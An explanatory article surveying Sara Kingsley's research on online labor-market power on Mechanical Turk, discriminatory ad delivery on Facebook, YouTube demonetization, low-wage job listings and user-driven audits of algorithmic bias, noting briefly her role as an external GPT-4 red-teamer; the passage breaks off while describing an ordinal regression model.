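# Sara Kingsley's work on labor markets, algorithmic harm and AI red teaming

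## From labor policy to research on online work

Sara C. Kingsley is a labor economist and a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how the systems affect them. In AI, she is known mainly as one of the outside experts who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before its release in March 2023. For *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers and reported Kingsley's suggestion that developers advertise the risks of AI the way food makers print nutrition labels. But most of her published work is about how digital platforms distribute work and income, and how the people on them can find the platforms' faults.

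Before turning to research, Kingsley worked in the US Senate for Edward M. Kennedy of Massachusetts, and then in congressional affairs at the US Department of Labor as a political appointee of the Obama administration. According to platform.coop's *Sara C. Kingsley*, a biography from a 2014 conference, she was the liaison to Congress for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Wage and Hour Division (which enforces minimum wage and overtime law), and two agencies that deal with pensions and other workplace benefits. The biography gives no dates for either post.

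By 2014 Kingsley was a master's candidate in labor studies at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and an intern at Microsoft. Her work for the company's legal arm covered net neutrality, competition among broadband providers and unequal access to the internet. At Microsoft Research, she joined the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri in a study of people who do small paid tasks online.

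The record of her degrees is incomplete. She signed the 2015 article from that study as "B.A., University of Massachusetts Amherst". A note in the article calls her a "Ph.D. intern", but this describes the internship and doesn't establish that she had a graduate degree. A later biography, XPRIZE's *Sara Kingsley*, mentions "graduate training in labor economics" without naming a qualification.

She then entered the doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science, where Chinmay Kulkarni advised her. In the summer of 2020 she was a fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, mentored by Rediet Abebe and Elena Glassman. Her project, according to Harvard CRCS's *Sara Kingsley*, was a computational platform for social work, built with Ricardo Sandoval of Vanderbilt University. She and Abebe also wrote a 2021 paper on data sharing in Africa with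 other researchers. In April 2023 the Financial Times still listed her as a Ph.D. researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Her own publication list, Kingsley's *Research*, runs to 2024 but doesn't include her degrees or current post, so it doesn't show whether she finished the doctorate.

Her later collaborators at Carnegie Mellon account for much of the change in her research. Jason Hong works on human-computer interaction, especially privacy and security that ordinary people can manage, and on bias in AI. Kenneth Holstein studies how to involve workers and other affected people in designing and evaluating AI. Motahhare Eslami and Hong Shen study how users notice and investigate harmful algorithms. Eslami, Shen and Holstein co-wrote *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), whose first author was Alicia DeVos.

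An algorithm audit systematically tests an algorithmic system for bias or other harm by examining its inputs and outputs. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users start the test and carry it out together, without experts directing them. The harm may be allocative, when a system withholds a resource or opportunity such as a job or income, or representational, when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group of people. Red teaming, a term from cybersecurity, means attacking a system to find its weak points. In external red teaming, people outside a developer try to make its AI system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. People use "red teaming" more loosely than that definition suggests, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that significant questions remain about what the term means.

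### The Mechanical Turk study

Kingsley's first research paper was about pay. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a website where firms and researchers could pay strangers small sums to do tasks that computers did badly, such as labelling pictures. Researchers who used it were surprised to find that paying more did not get them better work. Many concluded that the site attracted bad workers, but Kingsley, Gray and Suri suspected that the market itself was the cause.

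Kingsley, Gray and Suri presented a first version, *Monopsony and the Crowd*, at the Oxford Internet Institute in September 2014. It proposed that employers on online labor platforms have monopsony power, meaning they can set wages below the competitive level because workers have few alternatives. The textbook example is the only mine in a town. The economist Alan Manning, whose work they built on, had argued that almost any employer has some of this power because finding and changing jobs is difficult. The project covered three platforms, including Microsoft's own. The 2015 article that followed, *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, covers only Amazon's, and its title uses the more cautious "power asymmetries" instead of "monopsony".

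On the site, a person or firm known as a requester posted a batch of similar tasks and set the price of each. Workers searched the listings, picked a task and did it. The requester then accepted or rejected the result, and Amazon paid the worker only for accepted work. Workers could not appeal a rejection, and some requesters kept the output they had refused to pay for. Each worker had an approval rating, the share of their tasks that requesters had accepted, which determined which jobs they could see next. Some tasks were open only to workers with a "Masters" account, and Amazon did not disclose how it chose those workers.

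So a rejection took away a worker's pay and reduced their access to later jobs. Requesters faced no comparable penalty. The site did not show workers how often a requester rejected work, whether the requester answered messages, or how reliably the requester paid. Two other researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, had built a browser add-on called Turkopticon that let workers rate requesters, and Kingsley and colleagues found that it was widely used. It helped workers avoid bad requesters but could not restore lost wages or repair a damaged rating.

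The study drew on a survey, interviews and two sets of measurements. The survey had 317 respondents, 180 in the United States and 137 in India. A survey posted as an ordinary task would mostly reach people who like doing surveys, so the team hid the invitation inside other work. For instance, a link appeared after a worker had sorted ten emails. The team also interviewed 48 people in person between September 2013 and July 2014. EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), the notes of a seminar at which Suri presented the work, put the active workforce at about 10,000 a month. The article makes less use of the survey and interviews than their size might suggest. It reports no percentages from the survey and gives no figure for its claim that workers had widely adopted Turkopticon.

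The measurements provide stronger evidence. In the first, the team paid workers to drop a pin on a map where they lived and say how they had found the task. Over five weeks in April and May 2014, it collected 4,856 pins. Almost half the workers had come from online forums where workers trade tips, and most of the rest had used the site's own search. The team reasons that nearly everyone would have used the search in a market with adequate information, so time on forums is unpaid recruitment work that requesters have shifted onto workers. Because each job may last only minutes, workers must repeat this work over and over, while an ordinary employee does it once and is compensated through later wages.

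This is partly right, but the "almost half" figure comes from one task. The forum share was large in many of the busiest periods, as would happen if someone had posted a link and many people had followed it. A dull task that nobody recommended might have drawn far fewer people through forums. The authors also acknowledge that workers go to forums for company and advice as well as for tips about tasks.

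The second measurement used an automated copy of the listings from a single day, August 8, 2014. The most active 10% of requesters had posted roughly 98–99% of all tasks. The authors infer from this that workers have few alternatives to a small group of employers.

Later writers have kept citing that number, but it supports less than it seems to. It covers one day and counts tasks. Batches ranged from a single task to 39,588, so a requester with a huge batch of one-cent labels outweighs dozens of people offering better-paid work. Counting dollars or hours could have given a different result. A tenth of all requesters also may not be a small number of employers. The article says only that the concentration "could" bring market power.

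Finally, they point out that the requester sets the price before meeting any worker, so workers cannot bargain and can only take the offer, look for another or leave. Everyone who does the task gets the same rate, and they argue that more productive workers therefore aren't rewarded in proportion. This is only partly right, because payment by the task does reward speed. Someone who works twice as fast earns twice as much an hour. But it cannot reward care beyond what is needed for the work to be accepted, and the complaints about quality were about a lack of care.

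These imbalances are meant to explain the original puzzle. Good workers cannot tell which requesters are good, and requesters cannot pay known good workers more for the same posted task, so the two sides match badly. As evidence, the authors cite researchers who had begun to keep private panels of trusted workers, and two firms that posted work for clients, Crowdflower and SpeechInk, which had built their own reputation systems. These are signs of dissatisfaction with Amazon's system, but they do not show that bad matching caused the poor work. The authors say they had no platform free of these imbalances to compare with, so this part of the case rests on economic theory.

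To address wages, they suggest either a double auction, in which workers name the pay they want, requesters name what they will pay, and a rule matches the two, or tools that let workers quickly say what a fair price for a task would be. They also suggest live chat, though they doubt that a requester who needs thousands of people could talk to each one. To address information, they want the site itself to host ratings of requesters, with workers choosing what the ratings measure. *Operating an employer reputation system*, by Silberman and Irani, who ran Turkopticon, treats the choice between built-in and independent ratings as a trade-off. That is understandable, since a platform that hosts the ratings also needs the requesters' business.

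Kingsley's years in labor policy seem most evident in the article's legal proposals. The article argues that platforms avoided training workers or helping them cooperate because a court might take such help as a sign that the platform was their employer. Yet simply declaring platforms or requesters to be employers could drive them out of the market and leave workers without that income. The authors instead call for new rules written for this kind of work, enforcement against abusive requesters, and something like a fiduciary duty, which would require a platform to act in the interest of everyone who uses it.

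### How much power requesters have

Kingsley and colleagues say they cannot conclude that posting wages in advance gives employers market power, which would have been the article's most important claim. The reason they give is that they cannot show that requesters systematically pay less than workers' marginal product, which is the value that one more unit of work adds for the employer.

Economists usually get at the question through the elasticity of labor supply to a single employer, written *e*: the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when that employer raises pay by 1%. Suppose each completed task is worth *MP* to a requester, and *L(w)* workers take it at wage *w*. Profit is (*MP* − *w*) × *L(w)*. A small raise brings in more workers, each worth *MP* − *w*, but the requester must also pay the raise to everyone who would have come anyway. Profit is highest where the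 gain and the cost balance, and that condition rearranges to

wage / marginal product = *e* / (1 + *e*).

If workers leave an employer over a small difference in pay, *e* is very large and the wage is close to the full marginal product. If they hardly react, the employer can keep most of what they produce. This depends on the uniform price, because a requester who could offer a raise to newcomers alone would have no reason to withhold it.

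Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) estimated *e* on Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. Suri co-wrote the paper, so it is not wholly independent of the earlier study, but its methods are new. They first used records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks to test whether better-paid batches filled faster. A plain comparison gave no clear answer, since well-paid tasks may also be longer or harder. They therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict both pay and filling time from each task's description and other features, and compared only the differences in pay and filling time that the model had not predicted. This gave an elasticity of about 0.08. They also re-examined five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In three of them, different workers saw different offers for a task while browsing, and the elasticities ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. In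 the other two, people already at work got varying offers to continue, and the elasticities ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The weighted average across the experiments was 0.14.

Suresh Naidu, a co-author, explained this in a 2018 Good Authority interview, *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't*. He said that raising pay by 10% attracts 1.4% more workers, while in a competitive market the number of workers might double or triple. Doubling corresponds to an elasticity of about 10, which gives a benchmark for the formula.

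| Elasticity (*e*) | Where the figure comes from | Wage as a share of marginal product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Pooled result for workers browsing for tasks | 6% |
| 0.14 | Weighted average of the experiments | 12% |
| 0.5 | Top of the range for workers asked to continue | 33% |
| 10 | Naidu's competitive case, where 10% more pay doubles the workers | 91% |

At an elasticity of 0.14, a profit-maximizing requester would pay about 12 cents for a task worth a dollar. This is a calculation, and neither study has data on what a task was worth to the requester who posted it. Dube and colleagues themselves use a fuller model in which pay depends on both the elasticity for attracting workers and the one for keeping them. The concession of 2015 therefore still holds in the strict sense, but there is now good evidence that requesters *could* pay far below marginal product. The version that Dube, Jacobs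 and colleagues (2020) published in an economics journal again puts the elasticity at around 0.1.

The newer paper gives less support to the 2015 account of where the power comes from. It cites Kingsley, Gray and Suri for describing the problem but finds concentration among requesters an unlikely main cause, because there are many requesters for each worker and workers can easily see the tasks in one place. It favors the explanation that people like some tasks better than others and do not switch for a few cents. Naidu, in the interview, repeated the 98–99% figure and added that concentration alone "isn't a great metric of market power", though he allowed some role to all the causes, including the poor search tools. *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey of the field by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), likewise defines an employer's power by the elasticity and treats concentration as one possible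 source of it, along with search costs and workers' differing tastes. Kingsley's argument about search costs has held up better than the one about concentration. The puzzle about quality remains unresolved, because the elasticity measures how many people take a task, not how well they do it.

Stanton and Thomas got a different result in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, which studied a different sort of platform, a site for longer remote jobs such as programming and office support. They used data on about 170,000 openings from 2008 to 2010 and a survey of 113 workers in 2023. They estimate that workers and employers together gained $4.24 per hour worked over their next best options, and that workers got about 46% of this surplus. That share is not comparable with the percentages in the table, which measure the wage against everything the worker produces, but it is evidence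 against the view that online employers generally take nearly all the gain. It is especially striking because roughly 16,600 people applied for work on the site in an average month and only about 1,100 got any.

Workers on this site name their own hourly rate when they apply. The average buyer considers only 18 applicants before deciding and sees them as quite different from one another, so a worker who is considered can ask for more than the bare minimum. Searching takes effort here too, but the effort falls on buyers, and workers benefit. Stanton and Thomas point out that Mechanical Turk uses a different form of contract, and their result does not contradict the 2015 article. If anything, it fits the article's broader claim that a platform's rules help decide who gains. But the two sites also differ in skill and length of job, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who sets the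 price. The result does complicate the advice to give everyone better information, because on a bidding site, a tool that helped buyers compare hundreds of applicants might well push wages down.

The search costs that Kingsley and her co-authors stressed also appear in these figures. Hired workers gained about $4.52 million over the 30 months, but this falls to $2.05 million when Stanton and Thomas subtract the value of the time all applicants spent applying, at five minutes per application. The two papers are closer on regulation than their opening claims suggest. Stanton and Thomas simulate a 10% tax on buyers, to represent the payroll taxes that come with employee status, and find that buyers post fewer jobs and both sides lose, even if the workers receive the revenue. Kingsley, Gray and Suri had feared much the same result from making requesters into employers. The simulation does not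 apply to their proposal for requester ratings, which would not tax buyers.

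## Audits of advertising, video income and job listings

At Carnegie Mellon, Kingsley expanded her research from what platforms pay for work to who gets a chance at work, housing or credit, starting with advertising. US law prohibits discrimination in ads for all three, but such discrimination is hard to notice online. Anyone who buys a newspaper can see its job ads, while Facebook chooses an audience for each ad, and the people it leaves out don't know they missed anything.

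### The Facebook audit

Facebook announced in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) that advertisers in these areas could no longer choose an audience by age, gender or zip code. The change was part of its settlements with civil rights groups.

Kingsley and four colleagues, Clara Wang, Alexandra Mikhalenko, Proteeti Sinha and Chinmay Kulkarni, then examined who saw such ads. For *Auditing Digital Platforms for Discrimination in Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2020), a workshop paper, they wrote software that collected 141,063 ads from Facebook's public Ad Library between October 2019 and May 2020. Machine-learning classifiers labelled each ad as housing, employment, credit, political or other. The team then compared the audiences for each category by age group and gender.

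Kingsley told The Markup (2020) that men tended to make up more of the audience for nearly all the types of credit ads analyzed, while housing and job ads went disproportionately to women. The gender mix varied widely between individual ads.

The Markup reported that the ads in the sample came from Facebook's archive of political ads, which sometimes included ads for jobs, housing and credit by mistake. Nobody knows whether these resembled Facebook's other ads for jobs, housing and credit. Advertisers also posted some of them before the 2019 change, when they could still exclude women or men. And a total for job ads counts an opening for a care worker the same as one for an engineer, so it doesn't show that women saw better opportunities.

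*Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), from Facebook's parent company Meta, described keeping all active housing, employment and credit ads across the US, Canada and the EU in its ad archive, the Ad Library. A repeat of the audit would then have a much better sample, though researchers would also need the age and gender of the people who saw each ad.

### Finding the cause of a skewed audience

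Even a perfect sample would not have shown what caused the skew. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) lists four possible sources. The advertiser may target one group. The platform's delivery system may favor one. The advertiser's objective can also skew delivery, because an ad set to maximize clicks will go to whoever clicks most. Finally, more men than women may be online that day, or rival advertisers may be paying more to reach women.

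Facebook's ban did not rule out the first of these. In May 2020 The Markup found a job ad from a Wisconsin health care agency that excluded people over 54 and selected for "African American multicultural affinity", a category Facebook had forbidden for job ads. Facebook removed the ad when the reporters asked about it.

The delivery system is harder to see. Each time someone opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction, and the platform scores each one:

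total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. If the system predicts that women are twice as likely as men to click, the first term is twice as large for women at the same bid. The ad then wins more auctions to be shown to women, although the advertiser didn't target them. The prediction can draw on users' past behavior, so it is difficult to separate users' behavior from the system's delivery of ads, even in principle.

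In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver and aimed them at balanced audiences. They found that Facebook's delivery could skew an audience without any help from the advertiser, and argued that limits on targeting would therefore not fix the problem. Facebook could have argued in its defense that the system was just finding qualified people, since US employment law allows an advertiser to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires.

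Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested that defense by buying pairs of ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. They ran both ads at the same time for the same audience, so time of day, competition and qualifications should affect the two about equally. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women, according to VentureBeat. In all three runs on Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a higher fraction of men. The team also tested ads for software engineering jobs and, as The Intercept (2021) reported, sales jobs. They found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain.

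They found no skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads with less skew than Facebook. The result doesn't prove that LinkedIn has none, especially since LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of the people reached.

The experiment makes Facebook's delivery system a plausible cause of the skew that Kingsley's team saw. It doesn't show how much of the skew the system caused, because it covers only a handful of jobs, which the researchers picked for their lopsided workforces. Kingsley's audit, by contrast, covers many real ads, but her team had no control over them.

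### Meta's attempt to even out delivery

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change delivery itself. Its Variance Reduction System starts from the people an ad could reach and works out what share of all recent ad impressions (single showings of an ad) went to each group. It compares this usual share with the group's share of the impressions for the ad in question. For gender,

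variance = ½ × (|men's usual share − men's share of this ad| + |women's usual share − women's share of this ad|).

If the usual split is 50–50 and an ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the usual split. The system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. The settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

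Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested this by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair. They switched it on by declaring the ad as housing, but the ads were for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the declaration. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance needed less correction, since it was already under 5% for 15 of 18 ads without the system.

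The comparison slightly favors Meta. Outsiders can't see the usual shares, so the team estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads will naturally look close to their own average.

In Kingsley's audit, the system worked less well for job and credit ads, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily, than for housing ads. When the team declared the hair product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they declared the same ad as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% it reached with the system off. The test was small, with one ad and three audiences, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

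With the system on, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups that the team compared saw less of it. The settlement permits this because it defines balance by impressions instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

Imana and colleagues outperformed Meta's system by splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group for less money. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents budget splitting as something advertisers could do themselves on any platform. But to reserve part of a job ad's budget for women, an advertiser needs to be able to target women, and Facebook removed that option in 2019 to prevent discrimination, so Meta would probably have to split the budget itself.

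### Demonetization on YouTube

YouTube places ads on videos and pays qualifying creators a share of the revenue. It demonetizes a video by giving the creator none of the ad revenue or by limiting how many ads it shows. Algorithms make most of the initial decisions, and creators had complained for years that these algorithms penalized harmless videos about LGBTQ people and Black communities. Some had sued, but US courts dismissed their cases.

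In *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity* (2022), Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues reported how creators understood and dealt with this. They interviewed 20 creators and coded 580 tweets, only 176 of them about the LGBTQ case. They also analyzed 29 videos on that case, four videos on harms to Black creators, and ten news articles.

Individual losses of ad income in the interviews and court documents ranged from under $1,000 to more than $10,200. Creators also believed that demonetized videos became harder to find, so that they lost viewers and therefore sponsors. In one lawsuit, a creator reported that the fee for a sponsored video had fallen from $8,000 to $800. Even a successful appeal could come too late, since most views arrive in the first few days. Creators spent unpaid hours re-editing videos and guessing at the rules, much as workers on Mechanical Turk spent unpaid hours looking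 for decent tasks.

Researchers in this field call lost income an allocative harm. Creators also complained of a representational harm, because the system seemed to treat ordinary videos about gay people as sexual or unsafe for families. The two harms could make each other worse. One reviewer of a film about a lesbian romance left "lesbian" and "LGBT" out of the video's tags for fear of losing ad income. If enough creators do this, ordinary videos about gay people become harder to find.

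Not everyone agreed about the cause. Some people on Twitter said YouTube demonetized almost everybody. Other interviewees blamed false copyright claims, or said that views from poorer countries earned less because advertisers paid less for them.

When asked what would help, creators said they wanted to know which videos YouTube was demonetizing and why, and to have some say over the ads on their work. Most liked the idea of a minimum payment. They also favored health insurance and a union, but had doubts about whether YouTube would ever provide insurance or tolerate a union. The paper discloses that Kingsley once worked for IG Metall, the large German union that had taken notice of the creators' campaign.

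All of this is testimony from people who mostly had a grievance, and Kingsley and colleagues present it that way. The sample also includes few of the people with the most at stake. Of the 21 people who answered the study's background survey, 18 were men, and the team recruited more straight white men who had made videos about LGBTQ people than LGBTQ creators who had done so.

### The creators' own audit

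Three YouTube creators had already gone beyond complaining. They suspected that words in a video's title could trigger demonetization, and they set up an experiment to check. Kingsley's team reconstructed it from the creators' report and shared spreadsheet, but did not replicate it or verify the results. It ran as follows:

1. The creators took 100 video titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ".
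2. They checked that the videos complied with YouTube's policies.
3. They wrote a second version of each title, replacing the LGBTQ words with others such as "friend" or "happy".
4. They uploaded the videos under the original titles. YouTube demonetized 33 of them.
5. They uploaded the same videos under the altered titles. YouTube demonetized none of those 33.

The design is good because only the title changed. Luck is a poor explanation for the result. If YouTube had been demonetizing a third of uploads at random, the chance of all 33 passing the second time would be less than one in 500,000.

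Still, 67 of the 100 videos kept their ads with an LGBTQ word in the title. The word evidently made demonetization more likely but did not guarantee it, so something else about the title or the video must have played a part. The creators also built a list of roughly 900 "demonetizing" words by testing words in titles, and this result is a reason to treat that list with caution. Kingsley's team counted 51 words on it related to gender, 33 to disability, 17 to sexual orientation and 16 to race. The list also contained "audit", "bias" and "evidence". One creator planned to consult it before making every video, which would protect that person's income but also spread the self-censorship that the interviewees described.

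Dunna, Keith and colleagues published a much larger measurement the same year in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*. From July to September 2020, their software loaded each newly uploaded video at least once every two hours and checked the page's code for ads. At that time YouTube put ads only on monetized videos, so a video without ads was earning nothing. (The method stopped working when YouTube changed this policy in November 2020.) Only 0.48% of videos lost monetization after having it, including those that later got it back.

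The 0.48% is far below the creators' 33 in 100, but the two numbers measure different things. The creators' audit tested decisions on uploaded videos. Creators could upload a video privately, get the algorithm's first decision within an hour, and change the title before anyone saw it. Dunna and colleagues counted changes after publication, so the 0.48% excludes videos that YouTube had refused from the start. It is also not a simple average for YouTube, since they deliberately included extra channels that were likely to be controversial.

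The measurements support the interviewees on several points. Smaller channels lost monetization more often and more quickly, and regained it less often and more slowly. YouTube's policy prioritized videos with heavy traffic for human review, so part of larger channels' advantage was by design. Videos that changed status took a median of nearly five days to reach their final status, by which time they may already have received most of their views. Demonetization was also associated with slower growth in a channel's views, by an estimated 11.8 percentage points on average and 30.3 points for channels with 100,000 to a million subscribers.

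The charge of bias against LGBTQ videos remains unproven. Dunna and colleagues found higher rates of demonetization for some topics. They reviewed the videos by hand and found an ordinary explanation, such as copyright, for many of the decisions, but not for several others.

### Job listings with missing information

Kingsley's 2024 study went back to job ads, this time from the reader's side. Her co-lead was M. Six Silberman, co-creator of the requester-rating tool Turkopticon. Kingsley, Silberman and colleagues (2024), in *'Your Duties Are To Sweep A Floor Remotely'*, interviewed 27 people in the United States who had looked for work in the past two years and had earned $45,000 or less in the past year. They selected them through a 103-question survey. (The methods section gives 638 respondents to this survey, the introduction 293.)

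Interviewees complained mainly that listings left out or obscured information they needed. Jobs advertised at "up to $20 an hour" often paid far less. A remote job turned out to require training in an office several states away. "Full-time" could mean 35 hours or 40, which matters to someone paying for childcare by the hour. One woman applied for a secretarial job and found that the employer wanted accounting work she wasn't licensed to do. Two disabled interviewees were put off by desk jobs that required lifting 50 pounds or standing for hours.

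Some listings offered no job. The people who posted them wanted personal data, an advance payment for a "background check" or, in one case, more Instagram followers.

People learned to avoid listings with warning signs such as vague pay, but real employers in low-wage work also write vague ads, so people missed real jobs and still came across some fake ones. Others stopped being selective and sent the same application everywhere. One driver had applied for thousands of jobs on Indeed and got three or four interviews. Mass applications make things worse for everybody, because employers have more to read and answer fewer people. Smaller sites for a single occupation worked better for some. Personal contacts also helped, but immigrants and disabled people often lacked them.

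These interviews are also relevant to the Facebook audit. Seeing more job ads is an advantage only if the jobs are worth having, and an audit that counts views doesn't measure job quality.

Most earlier research on low-income job search tried to help job-seekers through training or better tools. Kingsley and colleagues argue that the trouble lies mainly with employers and platforms. They recommend that employers answer every applicant, take down ads for filled posts and drop requirements the job doesn't need. They also suggest that platforms display how often each employer replies and let employers pause an ad once enough people have applied. Many of these recommendations came from the interviewees. The displayed reply rates resemble the requester ratings in Kingsley's 2015 article.

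The interviews can't establish how common bad listings are, or how many more people would find work if listings improved. The team recruited online and in English, and interviewed no Asian people and only one person aged 65 or over. Much of the testimony comes from the pandemic, an unusual time to look for a job.

Platforms and employers may not act on the advice. Several interviewees suspected that platforms keep bad ads because they are paid to run them, and that employers gain by hiding the wage. One interviewee, who had resented ads with no wage when looking for work, later started a business and left the wage out of their own ads. The authors accept that regulation may be necessary.

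## Studies of ordinary users as auditors

The YouTube creators looked for a fault because they were losing money, a clue that outside experts don't have. Some harms appear only when people use a system in a setting or for a purpose that no tester anticipated. DeVos and colleagues point out that experts may also lack the background to recognize a harm or know where to look for it. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, report an example from a teacher in Hawai'i. The teachers who saw an AI-generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom could easily tell it was wrong, but this teacher thought somebody in Kansas might well accept it.

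DeVos and colleagues asked 23 people to find harms themselves. The participants first searched Google Images while thinking aloud, then kept a 14-day diary of harmful behavior in any system they used, and finally discussed some of the cases in groups. They submitted 160 diary reports, on subjects including race, gender, disability, religion and body type. Their own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked. The team paid each person $5 a report for up to six reports. This rewarded finding something, but at least 22 reports came from people who had already reached the limit.

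### How users divided the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied what happens when thousands of people do this together. They chose four cases that people had discussed on Twitter:

- **Image cropping.** In September 2020, a PhD student noticed that Twitter's automatic crop seemed to favor his face over a Black colleague's. Other users posted tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other, and the crop kept choosing McConnell.
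- **ImageNet Roulette.** This art project by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen put labels on people's photos, often offensive ones, to expose bias in a well-known set of training images.
- **Portrait AI.** The app redrew photos as 18th-century European paintings and made people of color look white.
- **Apple Card.** The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported in 2019 that he had received 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns.

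The researchers collected 33,597 tweets by searching for keywords and adding the tweets that the results referred to. A machine-learning classifier removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 17,984. The researchers sorted 1,800 of these by hand into five roles, then trained a second classifier to label the rest.

| Role of the tweet | Image cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
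| Hypothesizing: proposes a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection: shares a result or experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: spreads news or invites others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualization: gives social or technical background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation: reacts emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

In each case, only 6–14% of participants posted more than one tweet. In the cropping case, 10,160 people posted 11,323 tweets, 3,378 of them on one day. The people who posted most were rarely the ones whose posts spread furthest. In three of the cases, only one account was in the top ten for both number of posts and spread. The most prolific account in the Apple Card case was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news sites.

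The shares in the table are approximate. The second classifier was 88% accurate, so it mislabelled roughly one tweet in eight. Errors could easily account for the smallest shares, since 0.1% of the ImageNet Roulette tweets is about four tweets. "Evidence collection" is also a generous label, since many Portrait AI users were simply showing off a portrait.

Li and colleagues argue that a single angry tweet, which would be useless in a conventional audit, can help by attracting journalists and regulators. Three of the four cases led to some action. Twitter dropped the automatic crop, about 600,000 images were removed from ImageNet, and New York's financial regulator investigated Apple Card. Portrait AI got little press, and its developer added an apology to the app's description without fixing the fault. These outcomes fit the argument, but the researchers chose cases that were already highly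 visible, so they can't say how often public anger achieves nothing. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak was among those who complained about Apple Card, so fame could also explain that result.

The Apple Card case was also the hardest for users to test. Anyone could upload a photo to test the crop, but testing the card meant applying for credit, which can affect a person's credit rating. The regulator found no illegal discrimination. In January 2022 the research team asked it for the data on 400,000 applicants, including their gender, race, income and credit limits. The regulator replied in June, in a letter copied to Kingsley, that it could not find a record with all of those details. It refused to release a spreadsheet with some of them, partly because Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had argued that this would help its competitors. The team therefore couldn't check the regulator's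 conclusion. Li and colleagues write that the state had lost the investigation files, which is a stronger claim than the letter supports.

### Who sees harm in a search result

Developers who want users to audit their systems have to decide whom to recruit. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) tested whether some people are more likely than others to see harm in the same result.

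They recruited 2,221 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. To get enough people from each group, they recruited in six batches: men, non-men, white people, non-white people, heterosexual people and non-heterosexual people. The survey took about eight and a half minutes and paid $12 an hour. Participants needed an approval rating of at least 90%, the same kind of requirement that made rejections so harmful to workers on Mechanical Turk.

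The team then excluded 7 people who failed an attention check, 13 who had seen the examples before and 22 whose answers a language model flagged as poor or contradictory. That left 2,179, the figure in the body of the paper. The abstract gives 2,197, apparently with two digits swapped.

Each participant saw four screenshots of image-search results in random order, one from each of these sets:

1. "professor style" or "doctor", which showed only men;
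2. "weddings" or "romantic couples", which showed only heterosexual couples;
3. "babies" or "CEO", which showed only white babies or only white men;
4. "flower" or "tree", the neutral set.

Earlier researchers and journalists had documented the bias in the first three sets. Participants rated each screenshot on a seven-point scale from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias" and explained their rating. They also answered questions about their identity, experiences and knowledge.

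Ratings like these have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 5 to 6. The team therefore used ordinal regression, which models the odds that a rating falls above each point *k* on the scale:

log [ P(rating > *k*) / P(rating ≤ *k*) ] = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … − *θₖ*

Each *x* is a characteristic of the participant, such as having a marginalized gender, and each *b* is that characteristic's coefficient, with the others held constant. The threshold *θₖ* sets how hard it is to get past point *k*. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio.

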